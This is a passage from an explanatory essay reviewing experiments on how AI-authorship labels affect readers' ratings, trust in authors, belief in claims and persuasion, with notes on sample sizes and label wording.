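The last result also held for good human writing. In the final experiment, 1,572 people read stories that had won a magazine competition between 2018 and 2022, so models had presumably played no part in them. Telling readers that AI had written a story lowered its appeal, and telling them that a person had written it using an AI model lowered it by almost exactly the same amount. These readers didn't make the distinction between AI-generated and AI-assisted text that writers' organisations and Amazon carefully draw. A novelist who admits to "using AI", without explaining that it was only for some research, could therefore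 put readers off as much as one who says that AI wrote the book.

Readers give up nothing when they rate a text, however. In one of the 16 experiments, people could give up a 10-cent bonus to read another piece by the same kind of author, and the AI label had no significant effect on how many did. The sum is tiny, but Abel and Johnson got a similar result when they asked readers to pay for the end of a story.

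Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, found no reliable penalty for naming an AI as the author, even in ratings. They had Anthropic's Claude write two stories of about 200 words and showed each participant one of them, with a human fiction writer's name, Claude's name or no author line. The 254 people whose answers they analysed rated the story's creativity and originality, how much they enjoyed it and whether they would recommend it. The average score was 4.72 out of 7 with the human name, 4.52 with Claude's and 4.37 with no name. These differences could easily be due to chance.

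This result is compatible with the larger study. The score was 4.2% lower with Claude's name than with the human name, which is not far from the larger study's 6.2%. But only about 80 people saw each version, so the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.64 points to a rise of 0.24. A penalty of 6.2% would be about 0.29 points, and an experiment would need roughly 370 people per label to have a good chance of detecting it.

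The wording of the label may have mattered too. Todasco and Cesare introduced Claude as "an AI system specialized in creative writing", which sounds more promising than "the AI tool ChatGPT". Text length is a less likely explanation, because Raj and colleagues found the penalty with poems, short prose and prize-winning stories. But neither study used novels, and readers who spend ten hours with a book might forget the label or resent it more.

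An average can also hide differences between readers. In Todasco and Cesare's experiment, people with a low opinion of AI were less willing to recommend the story when it had Claude's name on it, while people with a high opinion were about equally willing to recommend either version. An author whose readers mostly dislike AI could therefore lose much more than 6%.

### Effort and authenticity

The name had a far larger effect on how much work people thought had gone into the story. They typically guessed 148 minutes when it was credited to the human writer, six when it was credited to Claude, and 75 when it had no author line. People who guessed a longer time also tended to enjoy the story more.

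Thinking that a story took no effort may lower readers' enjoyment less than the correlation between effort and enjoyment suggests. If the effect were that strong, the lower guesses about effort should have reduced enjoyment by 0.6 to 1.0 points, but the actual difference was about 0.2. Either something else about Claude's name made the story more enjoyable, or the influence partly runs the other way, and people who like a story assume that its author worked hard on it.

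Raj and colleagues consider authenticity the best explanation. In every experiment that measured it, the AI label made the text seem less authentic, and the penalty was no longer significant once they accounted for this. The same doubt applies, since readers may call a story inauthentic because they enjoyed it less. To settle this, researchers would have to vary effort or authenticity directly, for example by telling some readers that the author spent two months revising a model's draft.

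### Trusting the author

Disclosing AI use seems to harm readers' judgements of authors more than their judgements of the texts. In *The transparency dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) tested how disclosing AI use affects trust in people and companies. They ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, and disclosure lowered trust in every experiment, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. AZ Big Media's *Researchers discover disclosing AI usage can backfire* reports that students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading, and that investors trusted a firm 18% less over its use of AI in advertisements.

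Glessmer (2025) explains in a blog post that the grading experiment also included students who were told that a human teaching assistant had done the grading, and students who were told nothing about it. Both groups trusted the professor more than the students who were told about the AI did. The professor would therefore have kept more trust by staying silent, as long as nobody found out.

Schilke and Reimann attribute the fall in trust to a loss of legitimacy, meaning that people are less likely to consider the behaviour proper for someone in that role. Disclosure makes it unclear who did the work. A person who admits to using AI can be trusted less than an AI system that does the same task alone. This explanation fits the 16% fall for the professor, since students may feel that grading is part of what they pay a professor to do.

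Neither rewording the disclosure nor making it compulsory prevented the loss of trust, so authors can't expect a law to spare them this loss, at least at first. But a law could make disclosure fairer by requiring it of everyone who used AI. Honest authors would then no longer lose trust to rivals who used it just as much and said nothing.

Trust fell further when somebody else exposed the use of AI than when people disclosed it themselves. The University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI work makes people trust you less* describes a difficult choice between a backlash now and the risk of exposure later. Disclosure is certain to lower trust, whereas concealment lowers it only if it fails. If disclosure lowers trust by 16% and exposure lowers it by 24% (an invented figure), staying silent preserves more trust on average unless the chance of exposure is above two-thirds. A reporter whose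 editor never checks would therefore gain by hiding the use of AI, while a novelist whose publisher runs every manuscript through a detector would probably do better to disclose it.

How much trust an author loses also depends on how much the AI did and on the kind of text. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2026), Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues showed 18 kinds of text, from a political speech to a thank-you letter, to 261 people in Japan. Participants rated each author, were told that AI had generated or edited a certain percentage of the text, saw those sentences highlighted, and rated the author again. Ratings of trust, competence, likability and kindness generally fell, and fell further as the percentage rose. Trust fell most for personal letters. After reading an apology that was supposedly only 10% AI, one participant wondered "whether it's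 truly sincere".

In fact GPT-4o had written all the texts, and the software chose the highlighted sentences at random. Participants wrote 929 comments to explain their ratings, and in 132 of them they complained of a mechanical or unnatural style. Many of these readers must have been criticising faults in the highlighted sentences that the other sentences shared. In another 144 comments, participants questioned the author's credibility or expertise, and in 103 they accused the author of making too little effort. In 183 they considered the use of AI appropriate, mostly for texts with less than half attributed to AI.

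The design probably exaggerates the effect, because asking participants the same questions before and after revealing a text's origin hints that their answers should change. The comparisons between kinds of text are more reliable, since participants got the same hint each time. Participants who knew more about AI lowered their ratings less.

### Believing the claims

Labels have smaller and less consistent effects on whether readers believe a text. UVA Darden's *AI disclosure dilemma* notes that, before ChatGPT existed, researchers had found that people were less inclined to believe news if they thought AI had written it.

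*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) has the best recent sample, a panel of 3,861 British adults drawn at random from postal addresses. Most experiments recruit volunteers from websites that pay people to answer surveys. All the participants read an article about universal basic income, a regular payment to every citizen, on a page designed to look like BBC News. For half of them, the article ended with an AI icon and the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence".

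The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale, or 4.1% of the range, and interest in the policy by 3.2% of the range. It didn't change support for the policy or general worry about misinformation. The label lowered perceived accuracy by only about 0.08 points among participants who had first read a short explanation of generative AI and its use in the news, compared with about 0.24 among the rest. The effect may therefore shrink as people get used to generative AI in the news, and may already have shrunk since the experiment in mid-2024.

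Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) measured persuasion directly in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. They asked 1,601 Americans how much they supported a policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes, before and after reading an argument written by GPT-4o. Some people saw a label saying the author was an expert AI model, others saw one saying it was a human policy expert, and the rest saw no label. Support moved by 9.74 points out of 100 on average. It moved 0.11 points more with the AI label than with no label, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.73 points less to 1.96 points more. The AI label could therefore have reduced the argument's effect by up to about a fifth, but a larger reduction is unlikely.

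The label also did not significantly change how accurate people thought the argument was, whereas it did in the British experiment. The word "expert" may have reassured them. Few people have firm opinions on the topics used, which should have made it easier for a label to make a difference.

Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* (2025), a policy brief by the same team, concludes that labels need support from other measures, such as media literacy education. That is reasonable if labels are meant to make propaganda less persuasive. But the researchers had corrected the factual errors in their messages, so the experiment doesn't show whether labels protect readers from false claims. If the label had made people resist these messages, it would have turned them against accurate information.

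In *Visible sources and invisible risks*, Lin and Zhang (2026) had GPT-4 write eight posts about health and food in the style of the social network Weibo, four true and four based on debunked rumours. Each of 433 people in China rated the credibility of all eight on a five-point scale. A red notice reading "Attention: The content was detected as being generated by AI" appeared on randomly chosen posts.

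The label made true posts less credible by about 0.21 points and false posts more credible by about 0.71. Without labels, people rated true posts about 0.84 points more credible than false ones. With labels, they could no longer tell the two apart, and rated false posts 0.09 points higher, a difference that could be due to chance.

Lin and Zhang suggest that readers regard AI as objective, which helps a false claim that sounds factual, but also as cold, which hurts a careful explanation. They also point to favourable attitudes towards AI in China. They proposed these explanations after finding the opposite of what they had predicted. Their study used only four false posts, and they know of no earlier study that found the same pattern.

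The finding that labels make readers doubt true claims has more support. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites an experiment in which labels on generated images made people more sceptical of true claims that accompanied them. The labels also made people less likely to believe false claims that accompanied the images, the opposite of the Chinese result. Until someone repeats Lin and Zhang's experiment with more posts, it is safer to conclude that labels can make people doubt accurate text than that they make people believe false claims.

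### How much a news label should explain

In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of disclosing AI use in news articles. One was a single line. The other was a paragraph that listed the tasks AI had done, stated that a human had reviewed the article and gave an address for reporting errors. They recruited 40 people, mostly around a research campus, and analysed the answers of 34. Everyone first read four articles without a disclosure. One group then read eight with the short version, and the other read eight with the long one.

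| Disclosure | Trust in the outlet, out of 15 | Decisions to subscribe | Articles whose source people checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9 | 50% | 31% |
| One line | 10.3 | 44% | 42% |
| Detailed | 9.9 | 28% | 46% |

The short disclosure did no clear harm. The long one lowered trust in lifestyle articles but not in political ones, and fewer people chose to subscribe after reading it. The 28% subscription figure represents only 10 of 36 decisions, though, and the subscriptions were imaginary. Nearly two-thirds of participants still preferred the detailed version when they saw both. Several of those who preferred one line suggested a short label with a link to more detail.

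Lower trust isn't always a mistake, so the table isn't necessarily a reason for publishers to tell readers as little as possible. According to the long disclosure for the most heavily generated articles, AI had done much of the "factual synthesis", and a reader who learns this has a reason to check the source. A good label would lower trust only in articles that contain errors. Prajod and colleagues didn't test whether readers could tell which articles those were.

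### Noticing and believing the label

Prajod and colleagues told their participants to read the disclosure before each article, and six of the 40 still missed it at least once. Todasco and Cesare put the author's name directly above a 200-word story, yet 43 of their 300 recruits couldn't correctly identify its author afterwards. All but one of them answered a question about the plot correctly, so they had read the story without taking in the name.

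These participants were in an experiment with little else to look at. More readers would presumably miss a label on a phone, among advertisements and other headlines. Both teams left the people who missed the label out of their main results, so their figures apply only to readers who noticed it. If a label lowers ratings by 6.2% among readers who notice it, and a third of readers miss it, the average fall across all readers is about 4%.

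Readers who notice a label generally believe it. In the experiment on persuasion, 94.6% of those who saw the AI label accepted that AI had written the message. GPT-4o had written every message, so the human label was false, but 89.3% of those who saw it believed it. This is a problem for any scheme that relies on an author's word, since readers seem about as ready to accept a false claim of human authorship as a true statement about AI.

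### Text without a label

Many readers don't assume that a person wrote an unlabelled text. When Gallegos and colleagues named no author, 39% of participants thought a person had written the message, 31% thought AI had, and the rest were unsure. The guesses about writing time suggest a similar mixture, because the typical estimate for the unlabelled story was between the estimates for the human writer and for Claude.

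Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, asked 69 people with training in machine learning or related fields to rate summaries of research papers. Participants couldn't reliably tell whether a model had written or edited a summary, but their beliefs about it, right or wrong, were linked to how clear and credible they found the text. Those beliefs may have affected their opinion of the text, or their opinion may have affected their beliefs. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reports that people tend to attribute pictures they like to human artists, whoever made them. Readers who enjoy an unlabelled generated novel may likewise assume that a person wrote it.

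Labels on some texts can change how people see the others. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes two earlier findings of this kind. When only some items carry a warning, people find those without one more credible, even after researchers explain how the warnings work. In the other study, people read profiles of Airbnb hosts, all written by humans. Believing that AI had written a profile lowered trust only if people thought the set mixed human and AI profiles. An AI label may therefore reduce trust more in a shop that sells both human-written and AI-generated books than on a site where everything is generated.

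Treating unlabelled text as human-written is risky if few people disclose their use of AI. By Russell's figures for American newspapers in the summer of 2025, 8.8% of articles without a disclosure contained AI text, compared with 9.1% of all articles. Readers who took the missing label as a sign of human authorship would usually have been right, but only because people wrote most of the articles.

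### What a human label adds

Raj and colleagues compared an AI label with a human one, but never with no label. The 6.2% difference they found could therefore mean that the AI label lowers ratings, that the human label raises them, or both. This matters to an author deciding what to print on a cover, because if the human label accounts for most of the difference, disclosing AI would lower ratings less than the figure suggests, and a human-made mark would raise them more.

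Nahar, Tripto and colleagues made both comparisons in *Label Over Logic?* (2026). In January 2026 they asked 505 Americans to judge the logic of 32 comments on news stories, half of which contained a fallacy, such as defending a practice only because it is traditional. Each person saw all the comments with the same label, or with none, and afterwards rated how much they trusted the commenter. People had in fact written all the comments with help from AI. Both ratings in the table are out of 5.

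| Label | Trust in the commenter | Logic of comments with a fallacy |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a human | 3.69 | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.39 | 3.37 |
| AI with human assistance | 3.06 | 2.59 |
| AI | 2.93 | 2.53 |
| No label | 2.83 | 2.40 |

The AI label made almost no difference compared with no label, while the human label raised trust by 0.86 points. The Villanova researchers also found that a "human" label raised the ratings of short stories, even those by ChatGPT. AI labels did some harm in other experiments, where the British participants and the students who rated a professor both reacted worse to an AI label than to no label. But part of what researchers call a disclosure penalty probably comes from the human label raising ratings.

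The bonus made people less careful. They rated sound comments about equally under every label, so the human label raised ratings only for fallacious ones. People who saw either of the two labels that put the human first also finished about three minutes sooner on average, which suggests that they checked less. The low trust in unlabelled comments may have been good judgement, since these readers had only the comments to judge by, and half were fallacious. They might have put much more trust in an unlabelled commenter who argued well.

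Nakano and colleagues provide another rough test of a human-made mark. In about 90 of their evaluations, participants learned that 0% of the text came from AI. Participants responded to this in 58 comments. Some wrote that their opinion hadn't changed, but many said they now thought more highly of the author's skill or sincerity. But they had answered questions about the author just before hearing about AI, so the contrast was unusually vivid.

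None of these experiments used a real mark, such as the Authors Guild's logo. Participants read a plain statement from a researcher, whereas a shopper has to notice a logo, know what it stands for and trust the organisation behind it. The experiments also did not record what people bought in a shop. A mark that raised a novel's rating by several per cent might not change its sales, because most people choose a novel by its author, genre or price, before they know how much they will enjoy it.

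### What readers take "AI-generated" to mean

Some of the penalty may come from readers mistakenly assuming that AI wrote the whole article. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, found that the label made people doubt headlines even if they were true or a person had written them. Participants who received no definition of "AI-generated" agreed most that it meant AI had written the whole article (5.11 on a seven-point scale) and least that it meant AI had chosen the topic (3.29). Among participants who received a definition, the label did more harm if the definition said that AI had written everything.

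Readers understandably take "AI-generated" to mean that a model did all the work. A two-word label has no room to mention that a reporter checked each fact, and "generated" describes a finished product rather than a stage of the work. But the mistake harms people who use AI lightly. Under Amazon's definition, a novel with a few generated sentences contains AI-generated text. If Amazon printed those words on the product page, many shoppers would assume that a model had written the book.

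More precise labels may help, but the evidence is mixed. Nahar and colleagues found that people understood "human with AI assistance" as a person's ideas polished by a model, and "AI with human assistance" as a model's ideas refined by a person. They trusted commenters with the first label more. Yet readers in Raj's experiments penalised fiction by a person "using an AI model" as if AI had written all of it. People may care more about who chose the words in a story than in an argument about the news. "Using an AI model" is also vaguer, because it doesn't indicate whether the person or the model did most of the work.

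Even a label that everyone understood correctly would describe only how a text was produced. A model's summary of council minutes can be more accurate than a person's. The label would help readers judge accuracy if they knew that machine-written articles contained more errors than human-written ones on the same subject, but whether they do depends on the model, the task and who checks the result. If 6% of a newspaper's generated articles contained a serious error, compared with 4% of its other articles, readers who distrusted every labelled article would be wrong 94% of the time.

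Lin and Zhang propose adding a second notice, such as "This information has not been independently verified". That would address accuracy directly, but they haven't tested it. If platforms put it only on AI text, readers might conclude that somebody had verified everything else.
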